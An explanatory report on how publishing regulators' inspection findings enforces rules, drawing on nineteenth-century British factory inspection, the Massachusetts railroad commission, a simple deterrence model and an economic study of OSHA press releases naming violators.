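# Publishing inspection and audit results to enforce rules on powerful technologies

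## How publishing inspection results can enforce a rule

Governments that set rules for dangerous or powerful industries usually also arrange for someone to check compliance. An inspector visits the factory, or an auditor reviews the records, and writes a finding on whether the company met a stated requirement. The government can keep the finding on file, send it to the company with a demand for repairs, base a fine on it, or publish it. Publishing a finding means making it available to anyone, with the company named. Regulators have published findings on railroads, factories, nuclear plants and restaurants, and legislators are now deciding how much the public should learn from audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models.

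The best-known slogan for publishing results, "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," comes from the American lawyer Louis Brandeis (1913). In *Other People's Money*, he argued that bankers should disclose the commissions they took for selling securities. His less famous but more useful argument in the same chapter was that filing the facts with a public official would be almost worthless, like letting a food manufacturer deposit its list of ingredients with a government department instead of printing it on the label. Britain had tried a disclosure law for company promoters, and he thought it had largely failed, partly because the statement went only to an official and partly because investors could waive their right to it. He wanted the commission printed in large type on every circular and advertisement so that buyers could not miss it.

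### Four ways of putting a company's conduct on record

Arrangements for informing the public differ in who does the checking and who controls the text.

- **A regulator publishes its own findings.** The legal scholar Sharon Yadin (2019), in *Regulatory Shaming*, gives the example of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, keeps a searchable public database of its inspections and names violators in press releases.
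- **A company must publish an independent auditor's report.** A body independent of the company examines it against a stated standard (a third-party audit), and the law obliges the company to release the result.
- **A company reports on itself.** US securities rules, for instance, make listed companies publish the ratio between the chief executive's pay and the median employee's.
- **Outsiders test and publish.** Campaign groups, academics and journalists do this without any official role, and usually without a right to enter the premises or see the documents.

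Only regulators' findings and compulsory audit reports can enforce a rule in the strict sense. In both, someone with access checks the company against a written requirement, and the company cannot simply choose to keep the result secret. Self-reports and outside tests are mainly useful for comparison.

Even when a report is compulsory, the company may keep some control over what the public sees. Redaction removes a passage from the public version, for example to protect a trade secret or security. A veto is a right to stop the report from coming out at all.

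### What publication is for

Publishing inspection results can enforce a rule in two ways. The first is by making violations more damaging to the company. Customers, investors, workers and others may treat a company differently after reading that it broke a safety rule, and what the company loses as a result is its reputational loss. If the experience changes that company's later conduct, the effect is specific deterrence. If other companies improve their conduct to avoid similar publicity, the effect is general deterrence, which economists have measured for OSHA's press releases.

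Publishing inspection results also protects the rule and the regulator. A company that dislikes a rule can lobby for its repeal, press for cuts to the inspectors' budget, or persuade the inspectors to be lenient. All of these are easier when outsiders don't know what the inspectors have found. With a public record, a legislator who proposes repeal has to justify it despite a list of violations, and leniency becomes embarrassing when an accident follows a clean report. Yadin adds that harsher sanctions become easier to pass if an industry ignores mild publicity.

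The evidence for this second function is mostly historical, since nobody can run an experiment on repealing laws. The rules behind publication can also be repealed. In 2016 OSHA adopted a rule that made larger employers submit their injury records electronically, and it planned to put the data online. By the time Yadin wrote, the agency was working to repeal the rule.

### Who can act on a finding

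Customers, the readers people usually have in mind, often put less pressure on companies than expected. For *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, Ernest Gellhorn (1973) interviewed US officials and the companies they had publicized. He found that warnings about food could ruin a producer, while notices about defective cars did carmakers little harm. He suggested that food warnings had more effect because food is cheap and people buy it every week and switch brands easily. He added that notices about cars were so frequent, covering almost every make and giving trivial and serious defects the same prominence, that most had stopped being news.

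Sometimes the published information is of no practical use to customers. The criminologist Judith van Erp (2010) concluded in *Regulatory disclosure of offending companies in the Dutch financial market* that the sanctions published in that market were unlikely to keep consumers from taking financial risks.

Investors can sell their shares or refuse to provide new money. *Naming and Shaming* (2021), a chapter on share-price studies, treats reputation as what a firm's partners expect to gain from future trade with it. An announcement of misconduct should lower those expectations and the firm's market value, so economists can try to estimate the reputational loss from the fall in the share price. Yadin cites research that found the first press reports of alleged corporate crime, such as fraud, cut share values by up to 5% on average. A privately held company has no publicly traded shares, but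 its lenders can still read the published results.

Insurers can respond to a finding by raising a premium or refusing cover, even if the general public never hears of it. Workers can quit, strike or bring the report to a wage negotiation. One aim of OSHA's 2016 rule was to give union organizers and plaintiffs' lawyers access to injury data. An injured person can sue and use the finding to help show in court what the company knew. Legislators can hold hearings, tighten the law or defend the inspectors' budget, which makes them the most important group for keeping the rule in force.

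Shoppers want a simple result, such as a grade on the door, whereas an insurer or a court can use forty pages of technical detail. One attentive reader with power over the company may do more to make it comply than many people who only skim the headline.

### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose that a company cares only about money. Let C be the cost of complying with the rule, p the chance that an inspector finds and reports a violation, and F the fine. Let R be the reputational loss if the people who matter take notice, and q the chance that they do. The company complies if

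C < p(F + qR)

The fine depends only on the violation being found and reported, which happens with probability p. The reputational loss also requires someone to read the report, so it occurs with probability p times q.

The following numbers are invented, in millions of dollars. Compliance costs 10, the fine is 1 and the possible reputational loss is 50.

| Situation | p | q | Expected cost of violating | Does the company comply? |
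|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine alone, no publication | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | No |
| Fine and publication | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 25) = 13 | Yes |
| Publication that few people notice | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 × (1 + 10) = 5.5 | No |
| Publication with lenient reporting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 × (1 + 25) = 7.8 | No |

To get the same company to comply without publication, the government would need a fine above 20 million, twenty times the actual one. Publication is therefore attractive to a regulator with small fines. But the margin is thin, because with everything else unchanged, complying costs the company more than violating once q drops below 0.38 or p below about 0.385. Lenient reporting, which appears as grade inflation where inspectors award grades, weakens enforcement more thoroughly because it reduces the expected fine as well as the expected reputational loss.

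The value of q depends on several steps. In Yadin's account, the right audience has to receive the message, agree that the company did wrong, and then act on it. If each step has a probability of 0.8, given the one before, q is about 0.5. If each has a probability of 0.6, q is only about 0.2. So three modest weaknesses, none of which would look like a breakdown to the regulator, are enough to move the company from complying to violating.

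R depends on three of the four factors that Gellhorn said give publicity its force: how strongly the public disapproves of the conduct, how much the firm depends on a good name, and how far the damage spreads beyond the offending activity. The fourth, the likelihood that the news reaches the public, is part of q. A supermarket brand scores high on all the factors in R, but a supplier of industrial parts with three long-standing customers may not.

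The model also leaves out time, and a Slovenian policy shows why that matters. *Shaming and Compliance*, van Erp's survey of the research, describes a study by Dwenger and Treber of an online list, first published in April 2013, of taxpayers who owed more than 5,000 euros. Taxpayers cut their debts by 8.5% before the first list appeared, with the largest improvement in industries that sell to consumers. Yet 96% of the businesses on the first list were also on the second. A business that has already taken the reputational loss may have little left to protect. Some businesses were probably also unable to pay, and publicity cannot fix that. Either way, it was the threat of publication that led taxpayers to pay, so a regulator that relies on this threat needs another penalty for companies it has already named.

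### Punishment before proof

The main objection to publishing inspection results is that publicity punishes before anyone has proved anything. A fine normally comes after notice and a chance to be heard. A court can also reverse a fine, but it cannot make the public forget accusations made at a press conference.

Gellhorn's leading example is the cranberry warning of 1959. On November 9, shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, urged the public not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon. He said they might contain a weed killer that had caused cancer in laboratory rats. Flemming had no evidence against cranberries from other states but would not call them safe, and he told a reporter that he would not be eating any that Thanksgiving. Virtually the whole national crop went unsold. The government later cleared 99% of it, and Congress paid the growers about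 $9 million in compensation. The scientist who had run the rat experiments, an employee of a chemical company, said that a person would have to eat 15,000 pounds of contaminated berries a day for many years to be harmed.

The episode is a stronger argument against careless warnings than against publishing inspection findings. Flemming spoke before inspectors had tested most of the crop, and most of the growers who lost sales had broken no rule. Gellhorn himself noted that most objections to agency publicity disappear when the agency holds a hearing first.

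A harder case is Bon Vivant, a small soup company. In 1971 a man died of botulism after eating its vichyssoise, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recalled first the batch and then all of the company's products. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month. Only five cans, all from the original batch, turned out to contain the toxin. The FDA had grounds for the wider recall, because it had found a faulty can sealer, undercooking and unreliable records. But the reputational loss far exceeded any fine a regulator would have set, and no official could adjust it.

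The usual reply is to propose procedural safeguards. Gellhorn proposed that agencies give the company advance notice and a chance to comment where feasible, keep to factual language, say when a charge is tentative, and retract errors as prominently as they announced them. His article was the basis for *Adverse Agency Publicity*, a 1973 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The recommendation accepts that publicity is often necessary to warn of danger when no equally effective alternative exists, but notes that few agencies had standards for it and that courts almost never reviewed it effectively. In European law, the same worry is framed in terms of the presumption of innocence. *Naming and Shaming in Financial Market Regulations* (2014) examines the Dutch practice of publishing offenders' names in light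 of that presumption.

This reply seems right for inspection findings, where a few weeks' delay rarely endangers anyone. But each round of comment gives the company time to press for milder wording, and a right to answer can become close to a veto if the regulator cannot publish until the company is satisfied.

### Yadin's case and van Erp's doubts

Yadin calls this tool "regulatory shaming", meaning an agency's publication of negative information about companies to serve a public goal. Shaming expresses disapproval, as when an agency ranks manufacturers as good and bad, whereas simple disclosure leaves the judgment to the reader, as when a food label states the grams of trans fat. Yadin makes three arguments for shaming. It is cheap, and it gives a regulator an option between a warning letter and the loss of a license. It is democratic, because citizens decide whether the conduct deserves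 a response. And the moral case against humiliating people mostly does not apply to corporations, because they have no feelings. Yadin concedes that shaming can over-deter, because the regulator cannot control how far the damage spreads, and a loss that a large firm absorbs may put a small one out of business.

Van Erp is more doubtful, largely because of the Dutch experience. *Naming without shaming* (van Erp, 2011) examines the Dutch financial regulator's practice of publishing sanctions with the offender's name. The publications deterred financial intermediaries in general, but deterred capital market firms much less. In the capital market, they made the offenses look less serious and the regulator look powerless. Intermediaries felt stigmatized and became defiant. *Messy Business* (van Erp, 2013) reports that the press often covered sanctions against banks and capital market firms as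 a power struggle between the firm and the regulator, and treated the underlying conduct as a gray area. In the later survey, van Erp calls naming and shaming a "risky tool" because its effects are so hard to predict.

Yadin and Van Erp disagree less than they seem to. Yadin's argument covers whether governments may use the tool and why it could work, and it already requires an audience that agrees with the regulator. Van Erp's evidence comes from a sector where that agreement was missing. Van Erp had argued earlier, in *Reputational Sanctions in Private and Public Regulation* (2008), that the conditions that make reputation powerful in private markets are often absent in public regulation. A missing guard on a machine needs less explaining than a breach of a securities rule, so q is probably higher for physical safety than for finance. Where the rule is technical and new, the regulator probably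 has to explain the harm as well as report the violation.

### What to ask of any publication scheme

Six questions bring out the differences between one scheme and another.

- **Who publishes?** A regulator, an auditor and the company itself have different reasons to delay or soften a report.
- **What do they publish?** A full finding, a grade and a summary with redactions give readers very different amounts to work with.
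- **How soon?** A report that appears years later may describe managers who have left and a danger that has passed.
- **Who can act on it?** This sets q, and the answer should name particular readers with some hold over the company.
- **What penalty stands behind it?** A fine, a closure order or a lost license still counts when readers lose interest, or when the company has no good name left to lose.
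- **What did the industry do?** Companies may comply, but they may also sue, lobby for repeal, or work on the people who write the findings.

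## British factory inspectors and Massachusetts railroad commissioners in the nineteenth century

Governments relied on printed inspection reports decades before Louis Brandeis compared publicity to sunlight. Britain sent inspectors into its textile mills from 1833, and Massachusetts set up a board to watch its railroads in 1869. The British inspectors could impose only small penalties and the Massachusetts commissioners could impose none, so both relied heavily on their published reports.

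### The inspectors and their reports

The *Factories Act 1833* barred children under nine from textile mills, except silk mills, and limited younger children to 48 hours of work a week and everyone else under 18 to 69. An 1802 law had relied on local magistrates to appoint visitors to inspect mills. Parliament acknowledged in 1833 that owners had evaded that law, partly because magistrates had not appointed proper visitors. The new law created four salaried inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. They could enter any working mill by day or night, question anyone under oath and issue binding regulations. At first they could also try cases themselves. Twice a year each inspector had to report to a Secretary of State on his visits and on whether the mills were obeying the law.

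The Act did not require anyone to publish these reports, but the Home Office routinely put them before Parliament. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons on 22 May 1856 that this always happened shortly after they arrived, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Newspapers often reprinted them. If the reports had stayed with the minister, they would have been the kind of official filing that Brandeis later dismissed as almost worthless.

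Some factory inspectors' reports described individual investigations in detail. In an 1836 extract reproduced by The National Archives, an inspector heard that boys had worked for two days and a night, until four o'clock on a Saturday afternoon. He could hardly believe it, so he put the same questions to every boy and got the same answers. He then checked the mill's time book and told one of the masters that he would punish the case as severely as he could. Later reports also included accident counts, surgeons' descriptions of injuries, and the inspectors' opinions on where the law was failing. In a January 1839 letter reprinted in The Peel Web's *Inspectors of Factories*, Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, reported after a tour of Manchester and nearby towns that many owners and workers were evading the Act.

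### Why prosecution was weak

The standard fine was between £1 and £20. An inspector or magistrate could go below £1 if the offense was neither willful nor grossly negligent, and could fine an owner only once a day for each type of offense, however many children were involved. In 1844 the inspectors lost their power to try cases and had to take them to local magistrates, many of whom were manufacturers. In *Leonard Horner* (1969), the historian Bernice Martin describes magistrates who acquitted on technicalities, set trivial fines, or ignored the intimidation of witnesses whose jobs depended on the accused.

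By Martin's account, Horner followed an informal principle of "minimal prosecution". He dealt with minor offenses by extracting promises and went to court mainly over working hours, usually after persuasion had failed. Thomas Milner Gibson, an ally of the mill owners, later quoted Horner's figures in Parliament, which showed 2,867 visits in a year and only 28 cases of wilful neglect that called for prosecution, about one for every hundred visits. Milner Gibson took this as proof that the owners were behaving well, but the low number could equally reflect how rarely Horner thought a prosecution worth attempting.

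Historians still disagree about how strict the inspectors were. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979) that they came to treat offenses by respectable mill owners as less than real crime. Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied in 1980 that the pattern of enforcement could be explained without such an attitude, because a few inspectors covering thousands of mills had to limit their time in court. A. E. Peacock's *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1984) disputed the view that magistrates were obstructive, since the inspectors won most of the cases they brought. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that child labor in textiles was already declining before the 1833 Act, which may therefore deserve little credit for the long-run fall.

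Peacock's conviction rate is hard to interpret, because inspectors who seldom prosecute tend to pick cases they can win. Martin's evidence partly supports both Carson's view and Bartrip and Fenn's. Horner breakfasted and dined with the leading manufacturers on his tours and felt at home among them, but he also faced a law full of loopholes, some of which interested parties had put there deliberately. Whatever the reason for so few prosecutions, many violations never came before a court, and the inspector's report was the only official account of them that outsiders could read.

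### Horner and the limits on working hours

In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior supported manufacturers against limits on working hours, arguing that the whole profit of a cotton mill came from the last hour of the working day, so shortening the day would ruin the industry. Horner replied in an open letter that children were not free agents, that better conditions and schooling would raise output, and that the best employers had already found this out. In his view, the law brought less scrupulous owners up to a standard that their better competitors already met.

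Parliament tightened the rules in 1844, cutting children's hours to six and a half a day and giving women the same protection as teenagers. In 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours. But the law did not set the times of day when those hours had to be worked, so owners could run a mill for fifteen hours and move protected workers in and out in staggered shifts, called relays. An inspector who visited in the evening had no reliable way to tell how long a particular child had been at work.

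Officials disagreed about whether relays were legal. According to the encyclopedia article *Factory bill*, the inspector for Scotland thought they were, and the inspector in Manchester thought they were not, but his local magistrates disagreed with him. In 1850 the Court of Exchequer held that the wording of the law was too weak to forbid relays.

Horner used his reports to press for a change in the law, persistently breaking a Home Office rule against raising controversial matters in them. His superiors often told him to revise his drafts, and at least once he refused. He also sent the Home Secretary unsolicited draft bills. Horner and his colleagues supplied information to reformers in Parliament, but Martin thinks Horner almost certainly played a more important part in closing the loopholes than those reformers did.

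After the court's ruling, Grey offered a compromise, which a later inspector, R. W. Cooke-Taylor, described in a passage reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*. Women and teenagers would work between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. The working day would therefore be ten and a half hours. The reformers gave up half an hour in return for a rule that an inspector could check with a clock. The compromise left out children until Parliament included them in 1853. The inspectors' reports were only part of the reason for this outcome. Mill workers had organized for years to win a ten-hour day, and by the late 1840s many of the larger owners had accepted regulation.

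### The fight over fencing

The Factory Act of 1844 required owners to securely fence "all parts of the mill-gearing", meaning the shafts, drums and pulleys that carried power from the steam engine to the machines. The 1833 Act had no rule about dangerous machinery. Leather straps ran down from long horizontal shafts near the ceiling. If a strap slipped off its drum, it could coil around the spinning shaft and drag up whoever was holding it.

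For about ten years the inspectors did not insist on fences for shafts more than seven feet above the floor, because they believed those shafts could not hurt anyone. Then workers died on shafts at eight, nine and ten feet. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Factories Bill*, John Cobbett, the member for Oldham, described how one of them, eighteen-year-old Luke Carter, was killed. Carter was holding a broken strap for a workmate to mend when it caught on a shaft almost eight and a half feet up. The official who investigated concluded that a strap-hook, a bracket that keeps a loose strap off the shaft, would have prevented the accident. The magistrates dismissed the case against the owner because of the shaft's height.

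On 31 January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would enforce the fencing law on machinery at any height. After manufacturers sent a deputation to London to protest, the inspectors explained that owners could choose their own method of fencing and recommended strap-hooks. Many mills in Yorkshire and Scotland fitted them. A large group of Lancashire owners refused and in 1855 formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers.

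The association's founders resolved to raise at least £5,000 and use it to pay members' penalties, according to resolutions printed in *Household Words*, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited. The fine for unfenced gearing was only £2 to £5, the Earl of Derby told the Lords (Hansard, 19 June 1856), so the fund could have covered a thousand fines at the highest rate. In the deterrence model, the penalty F was already tiny, and the association offered to reduce it to zero. It withdrew the offer in a report signed on 7 August 1855. *Household Words* credited its own articles with forcing the withdrawal, which is plausible, since the report came less than two weeks after one of them.

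Complying could cost much more than a fine. *Household Words* cited a Scottish factory that had fenced 350 feet of shafting for £6, but Derby said some mills had eight or nine miles of it. At the Scottish price, fencing eight miles would cost over £700. Strap-hooks were a cheaper alternative, but the association's members ridiculed them.

### Dickens's magazine against Harriet Martineau

Henry Morley, one of Dickens's regular writers, wrote most of the articles and took much of his material from the inspectors' reports. One of his most disturbing passages was about a girl who was playing on bags of wool when a shaft caught her pinafore. In *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy*, K. J. Fielding and Anne Smith (1970) traced the passage to a surgeon's entry, which few readers would have found for themselves, in the report for the half-year ending in October 1853.

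Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer on political economy who had also contributed to the magazine, sided with the owners. She argued in *The factory controversy* (1855) that shafts above seven feet were safe unless a worker climbed up to them, that the death rate was low, and that manufacturing would have to stop unless Horner's interpretation of the law was abandoned. She also accused Dickens of sentimentality and bad faith. The association published the pamphlet and paid her a hundred guineas for it. Morley replied in January 1856 with *Our Wicked Mis-statements*, which Dickens helped to revise.

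Both sides drew on the official accident figures and chose the count that suited them. Martineau used about 12 deaths a year, which covered only people killed by the shafts. *Household Words* counted all factory machinery and reported 39 deaths in the latest year, along with hundreds of lost fingers, hands and limbs. The inspectors' own figure of just over 40 people killed or maimed by unfenced shafts each year fits the dispute best. Martineau's number left out the maimed. Morley carelessly overstated the deaths in his article of April 1854, now on Dickens Journals Online, which put the toll at forty lives. Fielding and Smith judge the magazine's side accurate and Martineau's arguments wrong. Their judgment seems right on the main question, though perhaps a little generous to Morley.

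### How Parliament relaxed the duty

The owners went to court over the meaning of "securely fenced", and the Court of Queen's Bench ruled that they had to fence all mill-gearing, whether or not it was dangerous. On 29 February 1856 Colonel John Wilson Patten, a member of Parliament for Lancashire, introduced a bill that would let an owner who disagreed with an inspector about gearing take the question to arbitration, as the law already allowed for other machinery.

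Patten's best evidence was the inspectors' changing position on strap-hooks. In January 1855 Horner had written to owners that strap-hooks alone did not make a shaft secure. In March 1856 all four inspectors announced that hooks were enough for shafts above seven feet. Patten asked how a manufacturer was supposed to know what the law required. Cobbett answered that arbitration would make the rule ineffective, because under the existing system an owner could ignore both the inspector's notice and the arbitrator's decision unless somebody was hurt.

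On 22 May a member asked Grey for the inspectors' latest reports and for any letters they had sent him about the bill. Grey replied that the reports were still at the printer's. He would not release the letters unless a great deal of explanatory correspondence accompanied them, but acknowledged that three of the four inspectors opposed the bill. When the House voted 207 to 50 that day to proceed with it, members knew of this opposition but had not seen the inspectors' reasons.

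Even Lord Campbell, the judge who had given the strict ruling, welcomed the bill in the Lords. He said that the words of the 1844 Act were plain but that he did not believe its framers had meant them. Under the Factory Act of 1856, owners had an absolute duty to fence only the gearing that women, children and teenagers were likely to touch. Disputes about the rest could go to arbitration. The change did not entirely favor owners, because any who ignored an arbitrator's decision now faced a penalty even if no accident followed.

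### Why the reports helped one rule and not the other

Parliament tightened the law on working hours in 1850 after factory owners won in court, but loosened the law on fencing machinery in 1856 after they lost. The same Home Secretary was in office both times, and the factory inspector Leonard Horner was writing the same kind of reports.

The most important difference between working hours and fencing was probably who cared about them. Long hours affected every worker in a mill, and a mass movement was ready to use whatever the inspectors published. Unfenced shafts killed or maimed about forty people a year in scattered accidents, and the victims' families had much less influence than the mill owners. One opponent of the bill said that more than fifty northern magistrates, including 26 members of the Commons, had petitioned to be rid of factory legislation altogether. The Parliament that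 the inspectors hoped to sway with publicity therefore included some of the offenders.

The rule on working hours was also clearer than the rule on fencing machinery. Anyone could understand a working day from six to six, and an owner who kept to it wanted his competitors to do the same. "Securely fenced" was vague, and each time the inspectors tried to explain it, they gave their opponents another inconsistency to quote. Publication exposes the regulator's mistakes as well as the company's. That is generally healthy, but it can undermine a rule that the regulator has not yet worked out how to apply.

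### A commission that could only recommend

The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners had less power than the British factory inspector Leonard Horner. Its three members could examine the railroads, investigate accidents and recommend changes, but they could not impose fines or order repairs. If a company refused to make a change, they could report the refusal to the state legislature.

Charles Francis Adams Jr. had argued in print for a Massachusetts railroad commission and was its leading member for its first ten years. He thought that competition could not discipline railroads, because building a second line to the same town was usually wasteful. He also had little faith in detailed legislation, since legislators knew little about the business and heard mostly from lobbyists. He believed a permanent board could learn how railroads worked and set out the facts. In *Railroads: Their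 Origin and Problems* (1878), he compared the commission to a lens that focuses the scattered rays of public opinion on one point. He saw an advantage in the commissioners' inability to give orders, because they had to be right and had to persuade, and companies had less reason to fight them.

The worst accident of those years tested this idea. On the evening of Saturday, August 26, 1871, the Eastern Railroad was running crowded trains out of Boston, and many were late. A local train had stopped at the station in Revere, a few miles up the line, when an express bound for Maine came up behind it. To stop the express, its engineer had to whistle for brakemen to turn the hand brakes on the cars. The locomotive crashed into the last car of the local train, where escaping steam scalded the passengers and oil lamps started a fire. Twenty-nine people died and more than fifty were injured.

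The board investigated and published its conclusions, and Adams retold the story in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879). He gave more weight to how the managers ran the line than to the mistakes of individual crew members. Trains had backed up at a junction because the rules made some of them wait for others coming the opposite way. A telegraph message could have cleared the jam, but the company rarely used the telegraph to direct its trains, and nobody told the crew of the express how close the local train was. Better equipment already existed. George Westinghouse had patented an air brake in 1869 that let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive, and the Miller platform, a stronger connection between cars, reduced the chance that one car would plow through another.

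Newspapers and public meetings attacked the company, and the board pressed every railroad in the state to adopt the new equipment. Over the next few years Massachusetts companies, including the Eastern, fitted air brakes and Miller platforms to their passenger trains. Block signals, which keep a train out of a section of track until the train ahead has left it, cost more and spread far more slowly across American railroads.

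It is hard to say how much of this was due to the board. The Eastern also faced large claims for damages, and railroads in other states were buying air brakes too. The board's distinct contribution was to respond to anger at one company with a short list of improvements that every company could make, when managers would have been embarrassed to refuse.

### Why it worked in Massachusetts, and why later commissions got more power

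The business historian Thomas McCraw, in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), called Adams's board a "sunshine commission" and explained its success largely by its circumstances. Massachusetts already had a mature railroad network, and much of the ownership and management was local, so a critical report reached people whose opinion the managers valued. Adams wrote unusually well and chose his disputes carefully. He believed that the railroads and the public shared the same long-term interests, and he approached the companies as a critic they could work with. The legislature also supported him, so a company that rejected a reasonable recommendation risked a stricter law. Horner could not credibly make that threat when the fencing bill reached Parliament.

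These conditions were hard to reproduce. In Illinois and other Midwestern states, farmers wanted lower freight rates from companies whose owners often lived far away. Better brakes saved a railroad from costly collisions, but lower rates only reduced its revenue. Bad publicity was unlikely to make distant owners accept that loss, so Illinois gave its commission power over rates in the 1870s. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the ICC could not set future rates, and Congress gave it that power in 1906.

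Freight trains posed a different safety problem because their cars traveled over many companies' tracks, and a train could use air brakes properly only if enough of its cars had them. A company that equipped its own cars gained little until the others did the same. Brakemen were most at risk, since they climbed along the roofs to set hand brakes and stepped between cars to couple them. Their deaths attracted much less attention than passenger train wrecks. In 1893 Congress required railroads in interstate commerce to use air brakes and automatic couplers.

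Congress kept publication alongside these powers. A 1910 law let the ICC investigate serious train accidents and publish its findings, but barred anyone from using the reports as evidence in a suit for damages. As a result, investigators could write more freely, but injured passengers had to prove their cases without the reports.

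## Press releases about workplace safety violations in the United States

The best measurement of general deterrence comes from a policy that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 2009. The agency began issuing a press release naming the employer when the penalty from an inspection passed a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) used that cutoff to estimate how the releases affected other workplaces nearby.

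### The policy of 2009

OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016 among about 8 million workplaces, according to Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average workplace less than once a century. The average inspection in the years he studied led to about $4,600 in penalties, and about 1% of inspections passed the cutoff for a press release.

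Before 2009, OSHA's ten regional offices decided for themselves when to publicize a case. The offices for New England and the Southeast issued a press release when penalties reached $40,000, the Midwestern office used a cutoff of $100,000, and some offices issued almost no releases. In May 2009, headquarters set the cutoff at $40,000 for seven regions and $45,000 for the other three. It told its staff about the change but not the public.

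The regional offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for hazards including missing guardrails and improper wiring. In the release, OSHA suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

David Michaels, who took over the agency later in 2009, called this "regulation by shaming" and supplied stern quotations for national press releases. A July 2015 release described the failures of DuPont's safety systems after four workers died at its chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), an article about Johnson's study in the trade magazine *Safety+Health*, Michaels said DuPont's chief executive came to see him because of the release.

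### Comparing workplaces on either side of the cutoff

A deep recession was changing American workplaces around 2009, so comparing injuries before and after that year would not show the effect of the press releases. Comparing publicized employers with all the others would not show it either, because OSHA publicized the worst offenders.

Johnson looked only at penalties close to the cutoff. A plant with a penalty of $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one with a penalty of $39,000, because which side of the cutoff a plant lands on depends partly on luck, such as how tough the inspector was. But OSHA was supposed to publicize only the first plant. If inspectors later find fewer violations at workplaces near the $41,000 plants than at those near the $39,000 plants, the publicity is the most likely reason. Employers did not know about the cutoff, so they had no reason to bargain for a penalty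 just below it, and Johnson found no sign of penalties bunching there.

He matched OSHA's archive of press releases to its inspection database, using penalties issued between October 2009 and November 2012. He then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces within five kilometers and in the same broad sector, such as construction or manufacturing. The main comparison covers 9,761 of these later inspections.

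OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only about 24 percentage points, according to the online appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming*. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection around workplaces just above the cutoff than around those just below it. If the additional releases caused that whole difference, each release reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), or 73% of the comparison group's average of 2.3.

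There is good evidence that the releases had an effect, but that percentage is very uncertain. Johnson's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, which runs from about a fifth of the comparison average to more than all of it.

Several checks in Johnson's draft support the basic finding. When he moved the cutoff to arbitrary amounts, the difference disappeared. Nearby workplaces in other sectors did not improve. Between 2002 and 2008, a penalty above $40,000 was followed by fewer violations at nearby workplaces only in the two regions that already publicized such penalties. OSHA records violations only where it inspects, and publicity might change which workplaces have accidents or complaints that bring an inspector. However, the estimate was almost the same when Johnson used only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance.

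### The figure of 210 inspections

Johnson's most quoted result is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. He explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometers, and violations there were about 30% lower. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%. Reducing violations by 30% at 311 workplaces is about equivalent to reducing them by 48% at 194 workplaces (311 × 30/48). These inputs are rounded, and the published figure is 210.

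The 2017 draft gave the number as 40. That figure covered only workplaces within five kilometers, where there were about 20 later inspections per release, so most of the increase came from including workplaces farther away.

OSHA could not replace 210 inspections with a press release, because each release depends on an inspection that found serious violations. The calculation also counts only the improvement at the inspected workplace, although nearby workplaces may hear about an inspection without a press release.

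### Injuries

To measure injuries, Johnson counted the inspections that OSHA opened after a worker died or at least three went to the hospital. In the 2017 draft, the area around a workplace just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, 47% below the comparison average.

This number is too large to take literally. Only about a quarter of the cases involved an additional release, so scaling up as before would mean that each release prevented about half an accident, when the comparison areas averaged fewer than 0.3 accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that chance can badly distort such an estimate. The releases probably prevented some injuries, but the study is a poor basis for estimating how many.

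### Why employers responded

Johnson argues that employers responded because they feared what their workers would do. Workers who read that a similar plant nearby is dangerous may demand safer conditions or higher pay, or quit, and they have more leverage where unions are strong. In the published estimates for workplaces within ten kilometers, a release reduced violations by about 1.8 per inspection in areas with an above-median union presence and had essentially no effect in other areas. He found the same pattern when he compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay dues.

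Areas with strong unions also differ from other areas in their industries and politics, so this comparison is less convincing than the one at the cutoff. There is also some anecdotal evidence of pressure from business customers. Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer one week after a release about its violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. Company lawyers had told Michaels that their clients worried more about a release than about a fine.

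The releases may have worked simply by reminding employers that they could be inspected next. Michaels gave this as one of their purposes. Johnson tested a version of this explanation by checking whether employers mainly fixed the kinds of hazard that a release had described. Violations of the publicized standards and of all other standards each fell by 0.22 per inspection. Johnson took this as evidence against the explanation, but the publicized standards accounted for fewer violations to begin with, so those violations fell by a larger percentage, about 25% compared with 15%. Some employers may well have read the releases as a guide to what inspectors were looking for.

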